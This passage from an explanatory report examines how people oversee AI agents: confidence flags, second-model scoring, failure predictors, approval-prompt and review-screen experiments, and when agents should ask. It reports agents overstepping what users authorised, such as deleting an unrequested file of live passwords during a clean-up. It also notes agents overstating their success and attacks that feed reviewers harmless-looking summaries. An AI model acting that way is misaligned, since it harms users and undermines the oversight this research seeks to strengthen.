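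Rabanser and colleagues warn that stated confidence "may actively mislead users". A model whose confidence matches its average success rate can seem trustworthy even when that confidence doesn't show which tasks it will fail. They inferred this risk from the models' scores and did not test it on users, but the inference is reasonable. They suggest studying whether people would judge agents better if they saw estimates based on measured performance instead. Such a reliability display could not identify an individual bad action.

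### Confidence at each step

A person approving actions needs an estimate for each command, but most of the figures above are for whole tasks. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, using ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands to find and move objects. The simulator's expert planner can calculate how many steps remain to the goal, so the researchers counted a step as wrong if it increased that number. Agents had up to 50 steps, and at each one they stated their confidence in the step and in eventual success.

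At the first wrong step of a run, confidence averaged 86% for Qwen3.5-9B and 84% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's other results imply that its average confidence across all steps was also about 84% or 85%, so a reviewer watching its confidence would have seen nothing unusual when the run first went wrong.

The agents' forecasts of eventual success were even less useful. Lin and colleagues compared them with a predictor that knew only how many steps had passed. For Qwen, the step counter's AUROC was 0.76 and the agent's forecast scored 0.53. For Llama, the scores were 0.77 and 0.29, so Llama tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. Both models were also most overconfident near the end, when little time was left to fix anything. After a first error, about six in ten runs got back to where they had been, but at most one in ten of all runs with an error succeeded.

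These are small models. In a different setting, where the task was to answer questions by looking up articles, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro made forecasts that ranked successes above failures better than the step counter did. But those runs averaged fewer than three steps, so the step count provided almost no information. Gemini was also overconfident at every step.

The tools an agent uses also affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured the confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools, only on questions it got wrong every time. On one set of factual questions, training the model to use a search engine raised its average confidence from 86% to 97%. On competition mathematics, training it to run code lowered its average confidence from 97% to 87%. Code that fails produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always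 returns something that looks relevant. If larger models behave similarly, an agent that has just read several web pages may deserve more suspicion than its confidence suggests.

More reasoning may not correct agents' overconfidence. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents overestimated their own scores on average on long, specialised tasks, and that the amount of reasoning they did made virtually no difference.

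Step estimates are also hard to combine. Suppose an agent guesses which server the user meant, and its next two commands are right exactly when the guess is. If the guess has a 50% chance of being right, so does each command. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that both are right, but the true figure is 50%. If instead each command were right only when the other was wrong, the true figure would be zero. Lin and colleagues use a similar example to show that perfect calibration at every step guarantees little about the whole run. If an agent correctly shows 90% at each of ten prompts, its jobs could succeed 90% of the time or never.

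*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes three ways to combine the confidence estimates for each step into one score: taking the last, the average, or the lowest. Taking the lowest makes sense when a single mistake ruins the job, but it still relies on weak step estimates. In Lin's experiment, the step with the first mistake would often not have been the one with the lowest confidence.

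### Token probabilities, from the agent or a second model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. These probabilities can be used to estimate the model's confidence without asking it, by calculating how likely it was to write the proposed command. If the model gave the chosen branch name a low probability, it could easily have written a different one.

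The method has problems with agents. An agent can often write the same action in several ways, so doubt about wording can look like doubt about what to do. The agent also produces the probabilities before the command runs, so they can't reflect what the tool returns. The companies that provide the leading models generally hide these probabilities. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) gets round this by using the probabilities of a second model, which receives the same conversation, tool descriptions and proposed action, and estimates how likely the action is to be right.

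It can do so in several ways. In the simplest, the program asks whether the call is correct and reads off the probability that the second model would answer yes. Another looks at the specific values in the call, such as a date or a file name, and computes

log P(values | everything) − log P(values | everything except the user's request).

The subtraction matters because some values are likely whatever the user asked for. A default setting may have a high probability in both terms, and the small difference then shows that the request gave no particular reason to choose it.

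The yes-or-no method improved most on stated confidence where the agent was a poor judge of its own work. On 139 difficult coding problems, with a large model as the second model, the method had an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. On tasks in which agents operated apps by writing code, the scores were 0.894 and 0.788. But pooled over five sets of tasks, the average advantage was only about 0.02. When the user had left out information that the tool required, the yes-or-no method scored 0.517, barely better than chance.

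The value-based method can even rank actions backwards, because the most natural-looking call is sometimes wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise checking the direction of the ranking on labelled examples for each kind of work.

A small second model took about an eighth of a second to score a call, so an estimate could be ready when the prompt appears. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether its scores could be used to choose which calls a reviewer should see. They corrupted one call in each run and allowed only one call to be checked. Choosing that call by the second model's confidence led to a repair in 92% of runs on one benchmark and 65% on another, compared with about 40% for a random choice. This is the best evidence that a flag could direct limited attention well, but no people took part, and a corrupted call is probably easier to spot than an agent's own mistake. When the errors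 were the agent's own, passing only the more confident half of the calls raised accuracy among those calls by 5 percentage points on one benchmark and 16 on another.

### Agreement across repeated attempts

Another approach is to give the model the same input several times and see how often it proposes the same action. If four attempts out of five produce the same command, its confidence is 80%. Five attempts cost five times as much as one, and a model can repeat a mistake. In tests of two closed frontier models, Zhao and colleagues found that 94% to 96% of repeated calls were identical, so agreement had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. Agreement worked much better for models whose answers varied more, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81.

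Attempts can differ more when the whole run is repeated. *GraphACM* (2026) compares the steps in ten runs of each task by GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Consistency between runs predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.769 for stated confidence. Both scores are much higher than those from SWE-bench Pro. One likely reason is that a task counted as a success if at least half of its ten runs succeeded, so the scores measure how well each method separates easy tasks from hard ones, rather than good attempts from bad ones.

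That makes it a poor basis for an action flag. It also requires ten disposable copies of the agent's environment, because an action such as deleting a remote branch can't be repeated ten times on the real one. Failed runs can also be consistent.

Combining methods may not be enough on hard problems. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement, stated confidence and token probabilities on single questions answered without tools. None of the three reliably indicated by itself when the model, GPT-4.1-mini, should decline to answer. Averaging their rankings improved calibration on one set of science questions, but the set had only 50 questions, so the differences could be due to chance.

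### Training a predictor of failure

Researchers can also train a predictor on past runs labelled as successes or failures to estimate the probability that a run will succeed. The input might be the agent's token probabilities, its internal activity or the text of its steps. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses token probabilities from the whole run, so its estimate is more useful for checking finished work than for approving a command halfway through. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained predictors on the internal activity of three open models working with Bash (a common shell), databases and Python. These predictors did better than ones based on the models' visible output, but developers can't use this method without access to a model's internals.

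Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself to state better numbers. After each step, the agent received a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is 70%, stating 70% earns the highest reward on average, so the agent has nothing to gain from exaggerating.

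The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, tested in three simulated environments. Training on recorded runs raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. However, a formula using only the step number and output length did better than the trained agent in two of the three environments. Longer runs tend to fail, so a predictor can score well by relying on how long a run has lasted. After Hathidara removed the influence of run length, the trained agent still scored 0.63–0.81, so its confidence reflected more than run length.

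When Hathidara trained the agent on its own live attempts, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent had mostly learned which tasks were too hard. It could identify tasks it was going to fail from the first step, but distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task remained difficult.

The training labels help explain this. Each step is labeled with the outcome of its whole run, so even a harmless directory listing counts as a failure if the run failed. An agent trained this way learns to predict how the job will end. That could help someone decide which agent to check on, but it can't show which of 30 commands to refuse.

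Training can also make other signals less reliable. Before training, the agent's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three environments. After training, they scored 0.40 and 0.43 in two of the environments, which is worse than chance. A flag that works for one version of a model may therefore mislead after an update, so its designers would need to retest it each time.

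### The worked example with realistic flags

These results show how well a flag could work with today's methods. Each flag in the table marks 5% of harmless actions, as before, and the bell-curve model gives the share of harmful actions it would mark at each level of discrimination.

| AUROC of the flag | Harmful actions marked | Flagged actions that are harmful | Reading a flagged action pays above | Reading an unflagged action pays above | Catch rate from reading only flagged actions |
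|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (the worked example) | 80% | 14% | 3 minutes | 3.3 hours | 64% |
| 0.825 (second model, hard code) | 37% | 7% | 6 minutes | 63 minutes | 30% |
| 0.60 (typical of stated confidence on hard code) | 10% | 2% | 21 minutes | 44 minutes | 8% |
| 0.50 (no information) | 5% | 1% | 42 minutes | 42 minutes | 4% |

With an AUROC of 0.60, the flag changes the best policy only if the loss from a harmful action would be between 21 and 44 minutes. A reviewer who read only the flagged actions would stop 8% of all harmful actions, although flagged actions would be twice as likely as average to be harmful. The second model's flag is much more useful, but most harmful actions would still be unflagged.

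The conversion is rough because it assumes that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC figures show how well confidence separates correct work from incorrect work, but none of these studies measured how well it separates harmless actions from harmful ones. An agent's mistakes are often harmless, and an agent can cause harm without making a mistake.

### Flags that nobody notices

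The catch rates in the last column also assume that the reviewer notices every flag and reads the prompt because of it. Let n be the probability that this happens. If the reviewer doesn't read unflagged actions, then with the flag from the original example the overall catch rate is

0.8 × n × 0.8 = 0.64n.

The first 0.8 is the share of harmful actions that the flag marks, and the second is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches when reading them. A reviewer who notices half the flags therefore stops 32% of harmful actions. If reviewers catch only 60% of the harmful actions they read, the best result in the previous section's approval experiments, the formula becomes 0.48n.

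Whether this is an improvement depends on what the reviewer did before. A reviewer who used to read a random one in five prompts was catching 16%, and does better with the flag if n is above a quarter. If a reviewer who used to read every prompt starts skipping the unflagged ones, their catch rate falls from 80% to 64% at best. Skipping those prompts saves more than five hours of reading, which may be worthwhile, but it makes the review less safe.

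A designer might respond by flagging more actions. With the same discrimination, a lower threshold could flag 95% of harmful actions instead of 80%, but it would also flag 20% of harmless ones instead of 5%. The number of flags would rise from about 58 to about 208, and the share of them that are harmful would fall from 14% to under 5%. The overall catch rate would become 0.76n. If reviewers noticed every flag under the stricter threshold, lowering it would reduce the overall catch rate once n fell below 84%.

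Two changes are likely to lower n. Reviewers have less to gain from reading a flagged prompt, because it is now worthwhile only if the loss exceeds 9 minutes, up from 3. A mark that appears on one prompt in five is also more familiar than one that appears on one in seventeen, and the clinicians in Ancker's study accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more of them. Nobody has measured n for flags on agents' actions, so the size of the fall is unknown. A designer would have to test thresholds on people to find the best one, because the model's accuracy alone can't determine it.

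### Sure of the action, wrong about the permission

Even a flag with excellent discrimination would miss actions that work exactly as the agent intended but that the user never authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents, with approval prompts switched off, on 500 scenarios built to provoke such actions. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a file called `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted `.env.old`.

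That task is a success by the usual measures. The junk is gone, the command ran without errors, and an agent that reported 95% confidence that it would complete the clean-up would have been right. Better calibration would not help, and a predictor trained on task success would learn to rate such actions highly.

Agents can respect stated limits. In matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. Across agents and models, the rates without the statement ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%. These scenarios contained deliberate temptations, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower.

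A designer could ask the agent separately how sure it is that the user authorised the action, but its answer would rely on the same reading of the request that led it to propose the action. Qu and colleagues did not measure confidence, and none of the confidence studies above tested authorisation, so whether this would work is unknown.

Suppose that half of the harmful actions in the worked example are mistakes, and the flag marks 80% of them, as before. The other half are oversteps that the agent is sure about, and the flag marks only 5% of these, the same rate as for harmless actions. The flag now marks 42.5% of all harmful actions, and the catch rate falls from 0.64n to 0.34n. Nearly all the oversteps appear in unflagged prompts. The person who knows what `.env.old` contains could have caught that deletion by reading the file name, but the missing flag gave them a reason to skip the prompt.

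## What interfaces for reviewing agents' steps have achieved

A confidence flag can help a reviewer choose which prompts to read, and a better review screen would make reading them more worthwhile. In the rule p × k × L > t, it would raise k, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches when reading, or lower t, the time that reading takes. Few researchers have compared such screens in studies with people. Their results suggest that reviewers catch more when they get facts that the usual prompt leaves out. Rearranging or summarising facts that reviewers already have has brought smaller and less certain gains, and one redesign made people more confident about the errors they missed.

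### The full list of steps and three summaries

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research system whose agent uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its screen shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, a summary of each group of actions, and a series of screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can check an agent's work from such a record. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

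In the first study, participants used the standard screen to run three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list a website's tuna appetisers, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. After reading the log, another participant believed that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the cart held only two.

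Participants found the record long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Some noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted the answer anyway. The study didn't compare this display with another, and some failures occurred because the agent couldn't do the task. It therefore shows that people miss errors when given a full list of steps, but not that another display would work better.

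The second study tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A "citation" display gave a short written account, with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A "specification" listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. It then listed the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers made all three by hand, and participants could still open the full record.

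| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification but also took longest with it. However, each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. Participants disagreed about which display they liked. On average they ranked the full record last for overall preference, but those who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put the full record first because it had the most detail.

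### Why a sensible process is convincing

Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." This is a weak test of an answer, because a plan can be sound while one of its steps goes wrong. For example, an agent may open the right website, find the price page and multiply the price by four visits, but read the wrong price. In a flowchart, its run looks the same as a correct one.

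Suppose 60% of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process should then raise a reviewer's estimate that the answer is right only from 60% to 63%, so a reviewer who treats it as proof is badly overconfident. An odd process would be more informative, because it would lower the estimate to about 33%. Participants did catch some errors by noticing that a step was missing.

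The mere presence of evidence, such as a screenshot for every criterion they could think of, also reassured participants. They tended to check what was easy to confirm, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. A record of what the agent did also leaves out the pages it never opened. One participant complained that they could check only the path the agent had taken, when the web offered many others.

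The specification left out the process, so participants who saw it said they had lost the context. They went back to the full record eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display.

Passing tests can reassure people in much the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants could read the code and run it on their own examples, and the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They still handed in 43 of 71 such programs with the defect in place, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of those.

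In two other tasks, the checks failed visibly. Participants found 12 of 24 hidden defects that appeared in the very next task, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is weak evidence that a visible failure makes people more attentive only briefly. Across all the tasks, participants caught 39% of hidden defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards.

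### Requirements, assumptions and false confidence

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record. Their interface listed the task's requirements and marked each one with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Below the requirements, it listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying aquarium passes lived outside the state. Clicking an item opened the matching passage and screenshot.

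Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the new interface and four with a copy of the standard one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes for each answer.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

g = (new average − old average) ÷ pooled standard deviation × a correction for small samples.

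Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 seconds with the old one. The pooled standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is −0.67 standard deviations, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, a difference of 0.5 in either direction is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. If the times follow a bell curve, the average correct rejection with the new interface was faster than about 74% of those with the old one.

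| Measure | Standard interface | New interface | g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

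With 12 people, the intervals are very wide. The true effect on accuracy could range from moderate harm to a large improvement, and an experiment would need roughly 240 people to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18. The saving in time could be large or nonexistent. Only the interval for the rise in confidence about missed errors excludes zero, and it barely does. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every missed error as independent when the same person may have missed several.

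The new interface improved accuracy but does not seem to have helped participants catch more wrong answers. Going by the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each kind of answer, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The whole improvement came from the false-alarm rate, which fell from 8% to zero because participants rejected two right answers with the standard interface and none with the new one.

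Participants' confidence was also a poorer guide to accuracy with the new interface. With the standard interface, they rated their confidence at 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.8. If this difference is real, the redesign removed a drop in confidence that could have prompted participants to recheck wrong answers.

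The green ticks are a likely cause. The researchers made them by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident". But the new interface also added highlights, links and a list of assumptions, and the study can't separate their effects. Many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces that would appear in ordinary, hastier use.

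All of this concerns finished answers. A person answering a permission prompt has less to look at and can still prevent the harm.

### Showing what an action would complete

Hossain and colleagues tested the approval prompt itself on four groups of 20 volunteers. The group given a conventional prompt approved over half of the bad requests.

A second version added the exact details of the tool call, such as the recipient and the file name, to the conventional prompt's short description. A third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of all the agent's actions. The fourth, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, organised the same facts as the log around the decision. It quoted the user's instruction at the top, showed the exact action awaiting approval, and stated the combined effect in one place just above the buttons, with links to the recorded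 events behind it.

In the invoice example from the first section, the ledger showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The ledger included no verdict, so the reviewer still had to check this against the instruction to send only summary totals.

| Measure | Conventional prompt | With call details | With full log | Ledger |
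|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests approved (of 120) | 66 | 52 | 39 | 29 |
| Good requests approved (of 120) | 110 | 108 | 105 | 103 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Median time per decision | 16 s | 23 s | 39 s | 33 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 27 | 32 | 44 | 43 |
| Error in stated confidence (Brier score) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Reviewers became somewhat more suspicious as they saw more, and refused more good requests. But their d′ also rose, which means they got better at telling good requests from bad ones. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. Replacing the conventional prompt with the full log prevented 27 bad approvals, and organising the same facts into the ledger prevented another ten. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise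 of 3.8. The ledger may therefore add nothing to a good log except speed, and even the saving of about five seconds per decision has an interval that almost reaches zero.

Reviewers' confidence also became more accurate, whereas Magentic-UI's new interface seems to have made it less accurate. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The results may differ because Magentic-UI's ticks gave reviewers a conclusion about each requirement, while the ledger gave them a fact and let them draw their own conclusion. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two small experiments and nobody has tested it directly.

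The ledgers were better prompts but took more effort to read. Reading 100 of them at the median speed would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for 100 conventional prompts, and participants found them much more demanding. The participants were unpaid volunteers in a session of about 20 minutes, and someone who answers prompts all day, nearly all of them harmless, might stop reading the ledgers too. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare.

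The ledger also did not help with the hardest cases. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with the log and the same number with the ledger. A single statement may compress such a chain too much.

In this experiment, the statements of effect were always correct. In real use, software would have to derive them by tracing where each file's contents came from. When Hossain and colleagues tested their tracing software separately, it detected 107 of 120 violations, including 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. When some of the tools' activity went unrecorded, it detected 51 of those 80. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the summary might approve the violations that the software missed. Hossain and colleagues recommend an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries, which would measure this risk. Attackers might also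 exploit the reviewer's reliance on summaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks built to present reviewers with harmless-looking summaries.

### Rules about consequences

Interfaces can also let people set rules about consequences in advance. Yan had a group of 35 people do this before the simulated day of errands. For each of the four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose whether the agent could always act, had to ask, or could never act. Every group in the study saw the same plain-language descriptions of actions, so the experiment tested the rules and not the wording.

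The rules made protection worse. The group with rules stopped 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 60% in the group that approved every action individually. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so careless "always" rules were not the main reason. When the agent asked about unrequested actions, participants approved 133 of 199 (67%), compared with 40% in the group without rules. All 31 who received the request to call the airport approved it.

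It isn't clear why. People who have just written a rule may feel they have already dealt with the danger, or may take a prompt as a sign that the system is working. Some of the difference could also come from who took part, because Yan added participants only to this group after the initial random assignment. People in this group answered about 11 prompts each instead of 18, so fewer prompts alone did not make people stricter.

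### Explanations, previews and undo

A plain-language risk explanation describes why an action might be dangerous, for example that a command would delete files outside the project. It should help people who can't read commands, but reviewers don't agree on what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. An explanation that one person finds useful will therefore seem like a false alarm to another.

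Explanations are also safer alongside the exact action than in place of it. In Hossain's experiment, adding the details of the call to a short description reduced bad approvals from 66 to 52. Since explanations mainly helped the students in Tatasciore's study accept good advice, there is little reason to assume they would help reviewers catch bad actions.

A preview shows a change before it happens. For file edits, it is usually a diff. Reviewers want to see changes, and 73.9% of the 115 people in the full survey by Salerno and colleagues said they review agents' changes by hand. A preview shows which lines an edit will touch, but the reviewer still has to notice that a line is wrong. Dissanayake's participants missed most hidden defects with the whole program on the screen. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. A diff also doesn't help with a command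 like `cargo build`, whose harmful effects come from code that the prompt doesn't show.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and how. Their respondents seem to consider this too, as 69.2% are less willing to let an agent delete files. Such a label would give the reviewer an estimate of L, the loss from a harmful action, while a confidence flag gives an estimate of p, its probability. The two together would be more useful than either alone, because the reviewer could leave a doubtful edit until the final review if it can be undone, but would have to check an irreversible deletion before then even if the agent is confident.

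The label would have to be correct, however, and the agent program may be unable to determine whether a colleague still has a copy of a deleted branch. A reviewer who trusted a mistaken "can be undone" label would have less reason to read the prompt than one who saw no label. Salerno and colleagues based their suggestion on interviews and a survey, and did not build or test the label.

### Slowing the reviewer down

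Salerno and colleagues also suggest extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. Designers could make people wait or type something before the approve button works. The best evidence that such steps hold attention is Bravo-Lillo's finding that interacting with a dialog's important text kept the dialog effective despite repetition, but those experiments didn't involve supervising an agent.

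A forced delay does not ensure that people spend the time reading. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they dealt with a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. This difference does not show that slowing people down would help, because the longer time includes fixing the defect and people who suspect a problem take longer. Participants who caught a defect also spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, and were probably reading and thinking during that time. Someone forced to wait might just look at another window.

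Typed confirmation should work better when the mistake is in the text the person has to type. In the earlier example of the agent that deleted a file of live passwords during a clean-up, having to type `.env.old` would have drawn the user's attention to the mistake. Typing `report.csv` before sending it to the auditor would not have helped, because the mistake was in the file's contents. Typed confirmation therefore suits deletions and payments, where the name or amount can reveal the error, better than actions whose harm depends on earlier steps.

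Some products require closer user oversight when the risk is higher. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's browsing agent Operator has a "watch mode" that requires a person to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email. Operator also asks for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences and declines some high-risk tasks.

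### What products show

The survey by Wang and colleagues covers 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security add-ons up to April 2026, so readers can compare the designs that people use with those that researchers study.

| What the reviewer gets or does | Products |
|---|---|
| A request to allow an action, with almost no detail | ChatGPT Actions, Manus |
| The command or tool call as written | Claude Code |
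| An explanation of the risk | Gemini CLI, Microsoft Agent Framework |
| A preview of changes to files | Claude Code, Devin |
| A plan to approve | Devin |
| A summary that opens into details | Cursor, GitHub Copilot |
| A chance to edit the action before approving it | LangChain |
| Labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted | None (eight papers) |
| An automatic check against the user's request | None (five papers) |

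The last row is now out of date, because Anthropic's auto mode considers what the user authorised. The absence of data labels matters more, because the ledger needs the same kind of bookkeeping. Its software has to follow each piece of data through the agent's steps, so developers who wanted to copy the best-performing prompt in Hossain's experiment would first have to build that tracking. Wang and colleagues doubt that cost explains the lack of data labels, because no product has adopted even the simpler versions. They suggest that users find it natural to ask whether an action is risky, but not whether a source of data is trustworthy. The ledger may avoid this difficulty, because its software traces the data and shows the reviewer only the outcome.

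Products differ less in how they let people respond. Most let a person allow or refuse an action, and often save the choice. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study also wanted to propose an alternative. LangChain offers this by letting people edit an action's details before approving it.

A few designs that sound new are therefore already on sale, including risk explanations, previews and expandable summaries. The survey counts these designs but doesn't measure whether they help, and the two controlled comparisons of review screens tested other designs. Microsoft's framework also lets developers have an agent refer an action to a person when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. This setting determines whether the person gets a prompt at all, unlike a flag that the person reads.

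### The missing test of confidence flags

Searches of research preprints find no controlled experiment that put confidence or uncertainty flags on an agent's individual actions and measured whether people caught more bad actions. They find none for short sessions with no other task, and none for the long sessions or second tasks that would matter most in practice. A company may have run such a test without publishing it as a paper.

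The third Magentic-UI study probably came closest to testing confidence cues on an agent's work. It used ticks, question marks and crosses to mark each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. However, the marks were tested together with other changes and described a finished answer, and reviewers caught no more errors with them.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, compared marking uncertainty in a chatbot's answers on individual words or word fragments, on relations within the answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marking the words made people agree with the model more but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Marking relations or the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Those who saw relations marked also opened fewer links, made fewer web searches, and reported relying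 more on the AI.

That last result suggests a risk for approval prompts that use flags. Flags are meant to show people where to check, but people may assume that anything unflagged has already been checked. A reviewer might then approve an agent's unflagged deletion without opening the script that performs it. It is uncertain whether reviewers would do this, because a chatbot's user is looking for an answer, while a reviewer is deciding whether to allow an action.

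Some people do use confidence indicators as intended. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants described them as a guide to which of a chatbot's answers needed further checking. They also understood the indicators in conflicting ways, and many thought that confidence alone was not enough. Agents leave more room for confusion. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a probability could refer to the facts, the risk of the action or the soundness of the plan. Rabanser and colleagues list how best to express an agent's uncertainty as an open question, with options including a number, a high, medium or low rating, and behaviour such as asking a clarifying question. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study liked clarifying questions and wanted more of them, preferably grouped into one interruption. Unlike a score of 60%, a question such as "Did you mean the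 branches on the server too?" would show the user what the agent is unsure about.

The missing experiment would need many participants because harmful actions are rare. Suppose that one action in 100 is harmful and each participant answers 100 prompts, so each sees one harmful action. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 45% to 60%, researchers would need about 170 people with flags and 170 without. To find out whether a second task removes that benefit, they would need about 1,400 people in four groups. This is a lot for a university laboratory, but Anthropic's experiment with planted commands had 1,053 testers, so a company that makes agents could run a study of this size.

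## How to decide when the agent should stop and ask

A confidence estimate can be useful even if nobody reads it, because the program that runs the agent can use it to decide when to interrupt the person. The person then sees fewer requests and doesn't have to notice or interpret a flag. The estimate still has to be good, and the person must check properly when asked.

The simplest method is a threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that an agent asks for help if its chance of success is below a set level, or if the action is irreversible or would exceed a spending limit. A threshold for single actions does not account for how risk builds up over a job. Suppose the level is 90% and an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of ten steps right, independently of the others. It never stops to ask, although the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about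 60%.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the whole job as a scheduling problem. They calculate where to put checkpoints so that a person and an agent together finish the job correctly in the least time.

### Confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing

The researchers began by watching eight people supervise three commercial or open agents on five tasks, including booking a trip, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing a cooking game. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One agent let people take control at any time, but six participants said they were still unsure when to look. One participant found checking every step no better and would "rather do it myself".

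When something went wrong, most people followed the same cycle. They checked whether the current state was right (confirming). If it wasn't, they read the record from the beginning until they found the first mistake (diagnosing), then told the agent how to fix it (correcting). The agent then repeated that step and everything after it (redoing).

This cycle shows what a checkpoint costs and what it saves. Each one takes time to answer, but a mistake found early leaves fewer steps to search and fewer to repeat. If a person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish the job is

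T(i, j) = c + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | Time to confirm whether the current state is right |
| d | Time to inspect one past step while looking for the mistake |
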